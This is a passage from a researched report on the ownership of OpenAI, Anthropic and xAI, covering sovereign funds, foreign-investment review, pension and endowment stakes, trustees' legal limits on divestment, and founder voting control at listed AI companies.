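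If SoftBank had to raise cash, it would probably sell other assets before its OpenAI stake. It sold shares in Nvidia, T-Mobile and Deutsche Telekom to pay for that stake, and Son regards OpenAI as central to SoftBank's purpose. If SoftBank had trouble borrowing, it would therefore be more likely to stop buying OpenAI shares than to sell its stake.

### What the state funds own

Sovereign funds seldom reveal the size of their stakes in private companies, but developers often name them as investors when announcing a funding round. A dash in the table means that no investment is widely known, though the fund may still own shares that it bought quietly or through another fund.

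| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | October 2024 round; helped lead the March 2026 round | Helped lead the February 2026 round | December 2024 and January 2026 rounds |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | — | September 2025 and February 2026 rounds | December 2024 and January 2026 rounds |
| Saudi entities | — | Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers in 2024 | Kingdom Holding in 2024; Humain, $3 billion in early 2026 |
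| GIC (Singapore) | — | September 2025 round; led the February 2026 round with Coatue | — |
| Temasek (Singapore) | March 2026 round | February 2026 round | — |

MGX is a company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to invest in AI. Its founding partners were Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign funds, and the AI company G42.

Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund. PIF also owns about a sixth of Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's listed company. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, xAI's investors received SpaceX shares, which they have been able to trade on the stock market since June.

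### What the funds want

All of these funds want to make money, and AI investments have been extremely profitable. If the Mubadala-linked company that bought Anthropic shares from FTX kept them and matched the average gain that Grigera Naón estimated for the buyers, its $500 million investment had grown to over $13 billion by the time Anthropic listed.

The Gulf funds also exist to prepare their countries for a time when oil and gas bring in less. MGX says its purpose is to speed up the development and use of AI through partnerships in the United Arab Emirates and abroad. The Emirates' largest project is a planned data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, equal to the maximum Anthropic agreed to take from Amazon in spring 2026. G42 is building the first large part for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank involved. Saudi Arabia created Humain to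 do similar work.

These projects need American chips, and the United States government decides which countries can buy the most advanced ones. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Emirates and Qatar have also promised very large investments in the United States, which help keep them on good terms with Washington. A Gulf fund that sold its American AI shares in protest would risk its country's access to chips and its relations with Washington, as well as its own profits.

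Some critics think the funds have gone further in seeking favor. In 2025 MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, paying with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by President Trump's family. Democratic senators called this a conflict of interest because Trump's officials were deciding on chip sales to the Emirates. The White House denied any conflict.

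GIC invests the Singapore government's reserves and aims to protect their buying power over decades, rather than to replace oil wealth. When it led Anthropic's February 2026 round, GIC praised the company's safety along with its performance and scale. This is mild evidence that an investor can see safety as part of a good business, though GIC announced no safety conditions on its investment.

### Who can hold them to account

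MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser and a brother of the president. Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs PIF. Neither country has a free press or an elected legislature that could force its fund to sell. Human Rights Watch argued in a 2024 report on PIF that the crown prince controls the fund with few checks and uses its foreign investments to improve the kingdom's image. Many Western businesses avoided Saudi money for a time after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018.

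Foreign governments have more influence than citizens do. G42 held investments in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, and used equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. American officials worried that advanced chips sold to G42 might end up helping China. In early 2024, G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments and promised to remove the Huawei equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42.

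A state-linked Gulf investor can therefore sell for political reasons when it gets something valuable in return. But the Chinese holdings reportedly went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm connected to Sheikh Tahnoon, so the sale may have changed little about who profited from ByteDance.

Singapore's funds face more scrutiny at home. Temasek publishes an annual review of its results, and ministers answer questions about the company in Parliament. After losing the $275 million it had invested in FTX, Temasek cut the pay of its senior managers and the team responsible. Lawrence Wong, then the finance minister, told Parliament that the loss had damaged Temasek's reputation. However, Temasek was held accountable for a financial loss, and its AI investments have so far been profitable.

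### How foreign-investment review limits control

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It can require changes to a deal, and the president can block the deal or order a foreign owner to sell.

The committee can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control. For businesses that work with critical technology or hold sensitive personal data, it can also review a small investment that comes with any of these rights:

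- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings or nominate a member
- access to important technical information that is not public
- a part in decisions about the technology or the data, other than by voting shares

A foreign investor that is at least 49 percent owned by a foreign government must notify the committee before buying at least 25 percent of the votes in such a business. OpenAI and Anthropic probably both qualify as such businesses, if only because of how much personal information their users type in. A fund that buys a few percent and asks for none of the listed rights can usually avoid a review.

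Two investments in American AI chip companies show how the US government treats foreign investors that want more control or that worry it for other reasons. Prosperity7, the venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led an investment in the startup Rain in 2022. The government later forced it to sell its shares, Bloomberg reported in 2023. G42 planned to buy shares in Cerebras, and the two companies changed these to non-voting shares while the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States was reviewing the purchase. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that the committee had cleared the deal.

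Under these rules, a state fund can easily sell its stake but would struggle to use it to influence the company. Suppose QIA offered Anthropic $5 billion and asked for the right to stop the release of any model that failed a safety test. That right would give a foreign government a part in decisions about the technology, so the committee would almost certainly want to examine it. A condition requiring tests by an independent American organization, with no role for QIA in judging the results, would be less likely to cause problems with the committee.

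The funds' own commitments also discourage such requests. QIA, GIC and Mubadala belong to a group of sovereign funds that supports the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code from 2008 under which members should invest on economic and financial grounds and disclose any other considerations. The funds adopted it partly to reassure countries that feared foreign governments would invest for political ends. A fund could disclose a safety policy and still follow the code, but a host government might not welcome the precedent.

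### Anthropic and Gulf money

A year after Anthropic kept Saudi buyers out of the FTX sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He explained the decision to staff in a Slack message that WIRED obtained and published in part in July 2025.

Amodei's main reason was competition. He estimated in the message that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and said that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. Rivals were already taking the money. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and disliked that, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

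The message distinguished owning shares from controlling computers. Anthropic had opposed building very large AI data centers in the Gulf because an authoritarian government with the hardware on its territory could use it to gain military power or threaten democracies. A purely financial investor would get a share of the profits but no such capability. On this view, Anthropic could take the money and keep opposing the data centers.

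The message itself contained the strongest objection to this argument. Amodei warned that investors who might contribute to future rounds gain "soft power", which would make their later requests harder to refuse. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else, and refusing if the investors asked for more. This works only if Anthropic can do without their next investment. Non-voting shares and foreign-investment review would not help much, because an investor can exert this kind of influence without any formal rights.

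QIA joined Anthropic's $13 billion round two months later. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and MGX helped lead the round. Neither announcement named a Saudi investor. Nothing public shows that QIA or MGX asked Anthropic to soften its position on data centers or chip exports, although a private request would be hard for outsiders to detect.

Anthropic lost very little by excluding Saudi buyers in 2024, since their money would have gone to FTX. Excluding the whole Gulf in 2025 would have meant giving up new funding for itself, and Anthropic decided the principle was not worth that. Since its listing, Anthropic can refuse Gulf money much more easily. OpenAI has less choice, because Emirati investors were leading the autumn round that it struggled to fill.

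### Norway's fund and its ethics council

Norway also invests its oil wealth through a state fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, which is worth about $2 trillion and owns around 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. The fund publishes its holdings company by company and announces its votes before shareholder meetings. It generally can't buy private companies unless they plan to list, so it has had little chance to own OpenAI. It does own Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia and Meta, and it can now buy Anthropic.

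Parliament approved ethical rules for the fund in 2004. Some concern products, including tobacco, certain weapons and coal above set limits. Others concern conduct, such as serious human rights abuses, severe environmental damage and corruption. An independent Council on Ethics, whose five members the finance ministry appoints, applies them:

1. The council looks for companies in the portfolio that may break the rules, and investigates.
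2. It asks the company for information and lets it comment on a draft of the findings.
3. It recommends that the fund exclude the company or keep it under observation.
4. The board of Norges Bank, the central bank, decides. It can choose to press the company for changes instead.
5. If the board excludes the company, the fund sells its shares and then publishes the decision and the council's reasons.

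Such an exclusion would give a campaign to stigmatize AI developers most of what it wants, including a detailed public explanation.

The rules do not mention advanced AI. A campaigner could try to invoke the clause that covers other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms. The rules apply where there is an "unacceptable risk" that a company will contribute to such a violation, so the council would not have to wait for a disaster. But it would need to decide that building superintelligence violates a widely accepted norm, and many governments are encouraging the companies trying to build it. Norges Bank's investment managers have so far preferred to engage with companies. In a view on responsible AI published in 2023, they asked boards to understand and manage AI's risks.

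Norwegian politicians have also shown that they will limit this process. In August 2025 the fund excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar because Israeli forces were using its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property, and the US State Department objected. At the time, the council was examining technology companies that served the Israeli government. In November Parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the existing rules could force the fund to sell some of the world's largest technology companies.

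Those companies include the main owners of OpenAI and Anthropic and make up a large part of any global index fund. Norway's fund is still easier to influence than MGX or PIF, because Norwegians can see what it owns, argue about it and elect the parliament that sets its rules. But that parliament suspended those rules when they threatened the fund's largest holdings.

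## Venture funds and the pension funds and universities behind them

American teachers often can't find out whether their pension fund has money in OpenAI or Anthropic, because the pension fund typically owns part of a venture fund, which owns the shares. Norway's oil fund, by contrast, publishes a list of every company it owns shares in. Pension funds and universities are probably easier for a campaign to influence than Masayoshi Son or the Gulf funds. But they are limited partners, so the firm that runs the venture fund, called the general partner, chooses the companies.

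### From a teacher's pay to an AI developer

Part of a teacher's pay goes into a state pension fund every month. Several groups of people then make decisions before any of it reaches an AI developer.

| Step | Who decides | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher pays into the pension fund | State legislators, who usually make membership compulsory | The teacher, from a pay slip |
| The pension fund sets aside money for venture capital | The fund's trustees | The public, from annual reports |
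| It promises money to a particular venture fund | Investment staff, sometimes with the trustees' approval | The trustees, and often the public |
| The venture fund buys shares in an AI developer | The general partner | The limited partners, in confidential reports weeks or months later |

University endowments work in much the same way. At the University of Michigan, elected regents set the endowment's investment policy. *Absolute Return and Alternative Assets Commitments* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a 1994 rule that lets staff invest in a new fund from a firm the regents have already approved, if the firm's strategy and main investors are the same. Staff then report the investment to the regents for information only. For January 2026, the university reported its venture capital as a single total of $7.2 billion, or 31.7 percent of its long-term portfolio (University of Michigan,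 2026). A regent could not tell from that total how much was in AI developers.

Some large pension funds also buy shares directly. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which serves 343,000 working members and pensioners, invested in Anthropic's September 2025 round, according to Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised it. Members who dislike that investment at least know that their own plan made it. Most pension funds are too small to join such a round alone.

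Even the general partner may have little influence over the developer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the venture firm Accel owned 11.4 percent of Facebook and had a partner on its board when the company went public, and Benchmark was in a similar position at Uber. Anthropic, by contrast, took its first money from people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and more than 20 venture firms turned it down. Anthropic's co-founders control the general vote, so a pension fund that persuaded one of the company's venture investors would have won over only a minority shareholder.

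### Why a limited partner can't sell one company

A pension fund that joins a venture fund as a limited partner signs a contract to invest a fixed amount. The general partner, which manages the venture fund, asks for the money in installments as it finds investments, mostly over the first three to five years. A limited partner that refuses to pay an installment can lose a large part of what it has already invested. Venture funds normally run for ten years, but general partners often extend them by several more to wait for some companies to go public or find a buyer.

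The limited partner owns a share of the partnership, which holds the stock in the companies, so the limited partner has no OpenAI stock to sell. It can sell its whole interest in the fund if it finds a buyer and the general partner agrees. The buyer gets a share of every company in the fund and takes over any installments still due. Buyers usually want a discount because they know less about the companies than the general partner does and will also have trouble selling the interest. In 2024 and 2025, interests in venture funds often sold for 20 to 30 percent less than their reported value, though a fund with a lot of Anthropic stock would probably have done better.

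Suppose a pension fund with $50 billion promises $100 million to a $2 billion venture fund:

1. The pension fund owns 5 percent of the venture fund.
2. The venture fund invests $150 million in an AI developer. The pension fund's portion is $7.5 million.
3. The developer's value rises tenfold, so that portion is worth $75 million. The general partner takes a fifth of the $67.5 million gain, which leaves $61.5 million.
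4. This is 0.12 percent of the pension fund's assets, or about $250 for a teacher whose pension has $200,000 behind it.

The teacher would not actually receive the $250, because most state pensions pay a fixed benefit however well the investments do.

If the venture fund's other companies bring the pension fund's whole interest to $200 million, selling at a 25 percent discount gets it $150 million. The pension fund loses $50 million to get rid of $61.5 million of the developer, and also sells $138.5 million of companies nobody objected to. The venture fund still owns the same shares in the developer, so the developer's list of shareholders has not changed.

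When an institution owns a private developer's shares directly, the developer can usually block a sale. OpenAI has publicly warned that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent. Private companies also often have a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares themselves at the price an outsider has offered. So even if there are many willing buyers, as there were when FTX sold its Anthropic shares, the institution can't freely sell to them.

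These obstacles mostly disappear after a developer lists, though early investors usually have to wait some months before they can sell. The general partner can then sell the shares and pass on the cash, or hand the shares to the limited partners. Harvard reported a $2.2 billion stake in SpaceX two months after the company listed. Fortune's *Harvard fund discloses $2.2 billion stake in Musk’s SpaceX* (2026) notes that some of it may have come from private funds. Harvard had to report the stake because large money managers must list their American-traded stocks every quarter. No such rule covered the shares while SpaceX was private. The University of Colorado first put $150,000 into SpaceX in 2009 and later added more, partly through smaller funds, according to Chief Investment Officer's *SpaceX Exposure Drives University of Colorado’s 20.34% Fiscal Year Return*.

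Anthropic's listing could have the same effect. Before the listing, Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reported that some of the biggest public pension plans stood to gain from it. Plans that receive Anthropic shares from a venture fund will be able to decide for the first time whether to keep a stake in the company itself. But many limited partners routinely sell such shares soon after receiving them, so nobody would see a sale as a protest unless the seller explained it publicly.

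### The study of 182 pension funds

In 2026 four nonprofits tried to identify which pension funds had money in AI companies with military uses. Empower, a research group, did the analysis with the Business and Human Rights Centre, Open MIC and the Heartland Initiative, which press companies or investors to respect human rights. The Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* links at least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private, to companies developing what the nonprofits call high-risk AI.

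One study traced investment in 32 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose generative AI had current or possible military uses. It followed the money back through venture and private equity firms to the pension funds behind them. General partners usually put up less than 5 percent of a fund's money, so most of it comes from limited partners such as pension funds.

The groups object to AI that helps armies choose targets or watch civilians. They cite OpenAI's $200 million contract with the US military and reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the operation that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They praise Anthropic for keeping some limits on military use, over which it clashed with the US government, but still include it among the 32. A developer could meet most of their demands by refusing military work and still pursue superintelligence. A campaign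 against superintelligence would therefore find the list of investors more useful than the groups' argument.

The total of 182 doesn't show how much money is involved. A pension fund with $10,000 in one of these companies counts as much as one with $100 million. The total also covers all 32 companies, so fewer than 182 pension funds may have money in the three frontier developers. Outsiders often can't tell which of a venture firm's funds bought particular shares, so the total may include pension funds that backed a different one. But many venture firms keep their lists of limited partners confidential, so the groups probably missed some pension funds.

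The groups recommend that pension funds commit new money only if companies keep civilian data separate from military data. They also want pension funds to require general partners to report on military uses, write human rights checks into their contracts, set limits that would trigger divestment, and campaign together for these changes.

### Michigan's stake in OpenAI

The University of Michigan invested $20 million directly in OpenAI before Microsoft's first investment in 2019. Khosla Ventures and a foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman each invested $50 million at around the same time, according to The EDU Ledger's *Universities Are Betting Big on AI*. The size of Michigan's stake became widely known only in May 2026, when Business Insider reported on exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One exhibit listed a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion for Michigan.

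The $2 billion reported for the University of Michigan's stake in OpenAI may be a limit from the original contract. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and the university invested $20 million, which would cap its return at exactly $2 billion. Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* treated the figure as an estimate of what the stake would be worth when OpenAI listed, while The EDU Ledger warned that it could be a placeholder. OpenAI has since replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares, so the stake could be worth more or less than $2 billion.

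If $2 billion is about right, this investment equals 9 percent of the endowment, which was worth $21.2 billion in mid-2025 according to the University of Michigan's *U-M’s long-term investment portfolio generated 15.5% return rate in FY ’25*. It is also nearly four times what the endowment paid out that year to support the university. If the university sold now, it would keep its hundredfold profit, provided OpenAI allowed the sale and buyers paid a fair price. That would make the decision easier for the regents but less convincing as a protest, because the university would give up little.

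Mathews (2023), in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan*, used public filings and a records request to show that Michigan had invested in OpenAI and in its corporate venture fund. Michigan had also put $105 million and then $75 million into two funds run by Hydrazine Capital, Altman's venture firm. Even though Michigan is a public university, the size of its OpenAI investment became public only through a lawsuit. A private university such as Harvard or Stanford would not have had to answer the records request.

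### What limited partners can ask for

A limited partner can ask a general partner for special terms, but the best-known venture firms have more willing investors than they need. Michigan, which has put billions into venture funds, invested only $15.3 million in a $1.5 billion Andreessen Horowitz fund, or about 1 percent, Mathews reported. It had earlier committed $2.49 million to a Sequoia Capital seed fund, according to Buyouts' *UMich backs Kayne Anderson, Berkshire funds*. Michigan may not have wanted to invest more, but leading firms often let even large institutions invest only small amounts.

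An investor that asks a venture firm for too much can lose its place in the firm's funds. In 2003 Sequoia refused to let the University of California invest in its next fund after a lawsuit forced the university to publish the returns of the venture funds it had invested in. Sequoia was one of the four firms that led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026.

A limited partner usually gets special terms through a side letter, a separate agreement with the general partner. A pension fund could use one to bar the general partner from investing its money in companies that pursue superintelligence. The two sides would have to agree on which companies those are, which is hard when many startups build on the same few developers' models. General partners are also careful about what they grant, because other limited partners often have a contractual right to ask for the same terms.

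A more modest side letter gives the limited partner a right to be excused from particular investments. General partners usually grant this right for investments that would break a law or a written policy that the limited partner disclosed before joining. In the earlier example, the pension fund would keep its $7.5 million out of the AI developer, but the developer would still get its $150 million because the other limited partners would each pay about 5 percent more toward that investment.

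A leading firm might accept this, since it would lose little. But the pension fund would lose a lot, because a few companies usually produce most of a venture fund's profit. In the example, the AI developer accounts for $54 million of the $100 million the pension fund makes. Trustees could at least announce the written policy, which would give a campaign its public statement. But they would need to adopt the policy before joining the fund, so it would not cover money they have already promised.

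General partners should find reporting duties easier to accept. A pension fund could ask for the name of every AI developer in the fund and a yearly report on how each one tests its models. The trustees would then have this information, but the public might not, since general partners usually insist on confidentiality and some states exempt such details from their public-records laws. Sequoia's response to the University of California suggests that a firm with plenty of other investors may not accept even disclosure.

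A limited partner can also refuse to join a venture firm's next fund without breaking any commitment. Firms typically raise a new fund every two to four years. A refusal would worry a firm that has trouble raising money, but such a firm is less likely to own much of OpenAI or Anthropic. A leading firm would give the place to another investor and might not offer it again.

The Business and Human Rights Centre argues that limited partners underestimate their influence and should act together. It adds that a general partner's refusal to accept safeguards is a warning sign about the investment. A large group would be harder to replace than one university. However, the four pension funds at the top of a list by S&P Global (2026), led by California's CalPERS, had a combined total of about $19.9 billion in all their venture investments. That is less than a third of what Anthropic raised in that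 one round in May. Together, the funds could put real pressure on a venture firm, but much less on the developer.

Michigan was the only outside investor in Hydrazine's fourth fund, which gave it unusual leverage. It could have asked Altman for almost any terms before signing, though he could have declined and invested alone.

### Whether trustees may divest

Trustees of pension funds and endowments are fiduciaries, which means they must manage the money for someone else's benefit or for a charity's purpose. If they sell for ethical reasons and lose money, they may face a lawsuit. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026), in *Divesting University Endowments*, argue that American universities may divest for nonfinancial reasons only if the decision fits the university's charitable purpose, which is normally research and education, and the cost to the endowment is reasonable for that purpose. They suggest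 asking whether the university could lawfully have spent money directly on the same cause.

The first condition is harder to meet because donors give most endowment money for particular uses. Harvard's endowment pools more than 14,000 restricted funds. The university holds such gifts in trust, and trust law requires it to manage each one solely for that gift's purpose. A sale meant to discourage superintelligence would have to serve every one of those purposes, from a classics scholarship to an astronomy professorship. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think that, for these gifts, even a divestment that cost nothing would break the law. They say trustees might have to pay for any losses themselves, but describe this risk as uncertain.

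Divestment also costs more than it used to, because universities now rely on index funds and outside managers. Fidelity's "sustainability" index fund charges 9.5 basis points more than its fund for the whole American market, or $95,000 a year on $100 million. MIT has about 200 outside managers, and restricting what each may buy would probably raise fees and discourage some good managers. *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2026) objects to universities announcing that they have sold their "direct" holdings in an industry when they had few or none. Michigan does hold its OpenAI stake directly, so it could sell the stake without changing any manager's instructions.

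Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accept that a charity could avoid investing in something so abhorrent that it conflicts with the public benefit all charities must serve. But they think trustees would need a clear public policy against it, normally one that a government has confirmed. American lawmakers acted against apartheid and the war in Darfur before or while universities sold related shares. The University of California's regents approved an almost complete divestment from South Africa in 1986 only after the state agreed to cover their legal liability.

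No American law treats building superintelligence as abhorrent in this way. Supporters of divestment hope that stigma will make such laws possible, but on Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's reading, a university would need something like such a law before it could divest.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's reading may be too strict. They acknowledge that courts have decided very few cases like this, so they rely mainly on statutes and legal reference works. One of those works, the American Law Institute's 2021 *Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, would let charities consider unrelated social concerns that don't lower expected returns. They reject this for restricted gifts and note that the *Restatement* cites no supporting authority, but a judge could still follow it. State attorneys general have also rarely sued charities over their investments, although the two professors think political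 conflict over universities has made lawsuits more likely.

The Business and Human Rights Centre argues that pension fund trustees protect their members' money by avoiding dangerous companies. It calls pension funds "universal investors", which own a part of almost everything and need a stable society to pay pensions decades from now. The same reasoning could apply to superintelligence, since a catastrophe would destroy the rest of the portfolio too. But a pension fund would bear the whole cost of staying out of OpenAI, while its decision would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a tiny amount, if at all.

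The Centre also points to pension funds that exclude makers of controversial weapons, and to Norwegian and Swiss funds that have extended their exclusions to technology companies serving the defense industry, such as Palantir. These examples show that trustees in some countries can exclude companies, but they don't establish what American law allows. Britain has a clearer standard. Its Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, said in 2014 that pension trustees may act on ethical concerns if they have good reason to think members share them and the decision does not risk significant financial harm.

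State law governs American public pension funds, so legislators can order them to exclude an investment, as California's did in 2015 when they required the state's two largest funds to sell their holdings in thermal coal companies. Federal law requires trustees of private employers' pension plans to act solely in members' interests. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's argument about restricted gifts does not apply to either kind of pension fund. Public pension funds in states whose legislators favor divestment therefore have a simpler legal route to it than most universities do.

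Trustees everywhere may sell an investment because they think it will do badly. In March 2021 Harvard's president, Lawrence Bacow, defended the university's fossil fuel investments as consistent with its fiduciary obligations. Six months later he said such investments were not prudent because the economy had to move away from carbon. Trustees who wanted to call investments in AI developers imprudent in 2026 would have had to explain why, when those investments had grown many times over. They might find that easier after a crash, when selling would also mean giving up less profit.

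## Listed shares that carry little or no control

People who bought newly listed SpaceX or Anthropic shares in 2026 can sell them on any trading day, and both companies must now report regularly on their finances and risks. But the shares give buyers almost no say in what either company does.

Some investors objected before Anthropic listed. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, published a letter on 10 November urging caution, and also asked Goldman Sachs, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the listing. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* that investors had already been asking how the company would deal with concerns about its governance and transparency. The shares began trading on schedule.

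### How votes work at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out.

| Class | Who owns it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
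| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote covers nearly all shareholder decisions, including the election of the other three directors. Suppose there are 9 billion Class A shares with one vote each. Those votes must equal 49.9 percent of the total, so the single Class F share has 9 billion × 50.1/49.9, or about 9.04 billion votes. If every Class A shareholder votes for a proposal and the founders' company votes against it, the proposal loses by about 36 million votes. Issuing another billion Class A shares would not change the outcome, because the Class F share would then have about 10.04 billion votes.

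Public shareholders have even less voting power than this because the co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Anthropic has roughly 13 billion shares, of which at most about 9.4 billion are Class A once Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes are excluded. The founders therefore hold at least 18 percent of the Class A votes, which brings their share of all votes to nearly 60 percent. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote."

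The one exception is that if a majority of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal that 60 percent of Class A supported would then pass, so public shareholders could decide a vote if the founders were divided, perhaps over whether to slow down.

The trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. According to Zinner, the existing trustees, rather than shareholders, appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal.

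Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust's four directors can outvote the other three on the board, but the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay. The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Public shareholders would then control the general vote, but they would still elect only three directors, because the trust's share has no end date.

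### Control at the other listed companies

Few founders used to keep most of the votes when their companies listed. In 2025, 41 percent of American companies that listed had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reported by Lichtenberg.

- **SpaceX:** Before the company bought xAI and listed, Elon Musk had about 42 percent of its equity and 79 percent of its votes. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies refuse proposals from shareholders with less than $1 million of stock.
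- **Alphabet:** Class A shares have one vote, Class B shares have ten and Class C shares have none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of Class B, which gives them just over half of the votes.
- **Meta:** Mark Zuckerberg's shares also have ten votes each. They gave Zuckerberg about 61 percent of the votes in 2025 for about 13 percent of the equity.
- **Microsoft and Amazon:** Every share has one vote. Jeff Bezos owns about 9 percent of Amazon, and nobody inside Microsoft owns a significant part of it, so outside shareholders could win a vote at either company.

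### What shareholders could do with real votes

*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, examines whether shareholders who dislike what a company does should sell their shares or keep them and vote. It uses a model in which companies choose between a clean technology and a cheaper dirty one, and concludes that voting usually works better.

Suppose a company could spend $100 million on cleaner technology that would prevent $200 million of harm to other people. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100. That shareholder should vote for the technology if preventing $200 million of harm to strangers is worth $100 to them, and most people are at least that generous. If most shareholders think this way, the company will adopt the technology. Selling the shares instead would mean the seller no longer owned something they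 object to, but it would hardly affect the share price.

The argument depends on shareholders having enough votes to affect the outcome, which rules out Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and almost certainly SpaceX. It also depends on the votes reflecting what the owners want. Most people who own shares in Microsoft and Amazon hold them through funds, and the fund manager normally votes on their behalf. In the 2024 proxy season, Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies.

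Superintelligence is also a harder case than pollution. If giving it up would halve a developer's value, a shareholder with $10,000 of its stock would lose $5,000. They might accept that loss to prevent a catastrophe, but only if they believed the catastrophe was reasonably likely. A shareholder who cared a great deal about other people but doubted the danger would vote to continue developing it.

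Shareholders sometimes want a company to be less ambitious than its managers do. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner of Altimeter published a letter asking Meta to cut its staff costs by a fifth and spend no more than $5 billion a year on virtual reality. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day that week. Two weeks later Zuckerberg dismissed 11,000 people but kept the virtual reality program, whose division lost about $16 billion in 2023. If outside shareholders had held a majority of the votes, they might well have stopped it. They objected to the cost, and a campaign against superintelligence could similarly find allies among investors who think AI spending is wasteful.

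The wider evidence on listed companies and new technology is mixed. Shai Bernstein (2015) compared American companies that went public with others that filed to do so but withdrew. After listing, companies' own inventions became less important, measured by how often later patents cited them, and some of their best inventors left. But Philippe Aghion, John Van Reenen and Luigi Zingales (2013) found that companies with more institutional shareholders innovated more, perhaps because those shareholders were less likely to punish managers when risky projects failed. It is therefore hard to predict whether giving outside shareholders more power would speed up or slow down AI development.

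### Shareholder proposals on AI

American shareholders can ask a company to put a proposal on the ballot at its annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore even one that wins. The AI proposals at the largest companies have mostly asked for reports or closer supervision by directors. The table gives approximate results for five of them. For Alphabet and Meta, the last column relies on calculations by Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that sponsored both proposals.

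| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Support | Support without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2024 | A new board committee on AI | 10% | 11% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on the risks of false information made with generative AI | 17% | 54% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A similar report | 18% | 46% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how the company obtains data for training AI | 36% | 36% |
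| Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on whether its human rights checks prevent customers from misusing its technology | 26% | 26% |

Meta's result is the clearest example of founder control changing an outcome. More than half of the votes not cast by insiders favored the proposal, but its official support was only 17 percent. That total alone doesn't show whether the opposition came from insiders or from shareholders more broadly. The headline results at Meta and Alphabet therefore understate outside investors' concern.

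At Microsoft and Amazon, the proposals failed because most shareholders or their fund managers voted against them, not because of special shares. Both companies told shareholders that existing policies and reports already covered the subject. A proposal to stop developing superintelligence would presumably get much less support than one requesting a report.

None of these votes seems to have changed which models a company built. Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after 21 percent of votes supported an earlier proposal on false information, but it had already promised the White House such a report in July 2023. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, several months after shareholders filed the proposal in the table's last row. By then, *The Guardian* had reported that the unit was storing recordings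 of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and employees had been protesting for months, so it is hard to say how much the shareholders contributed.

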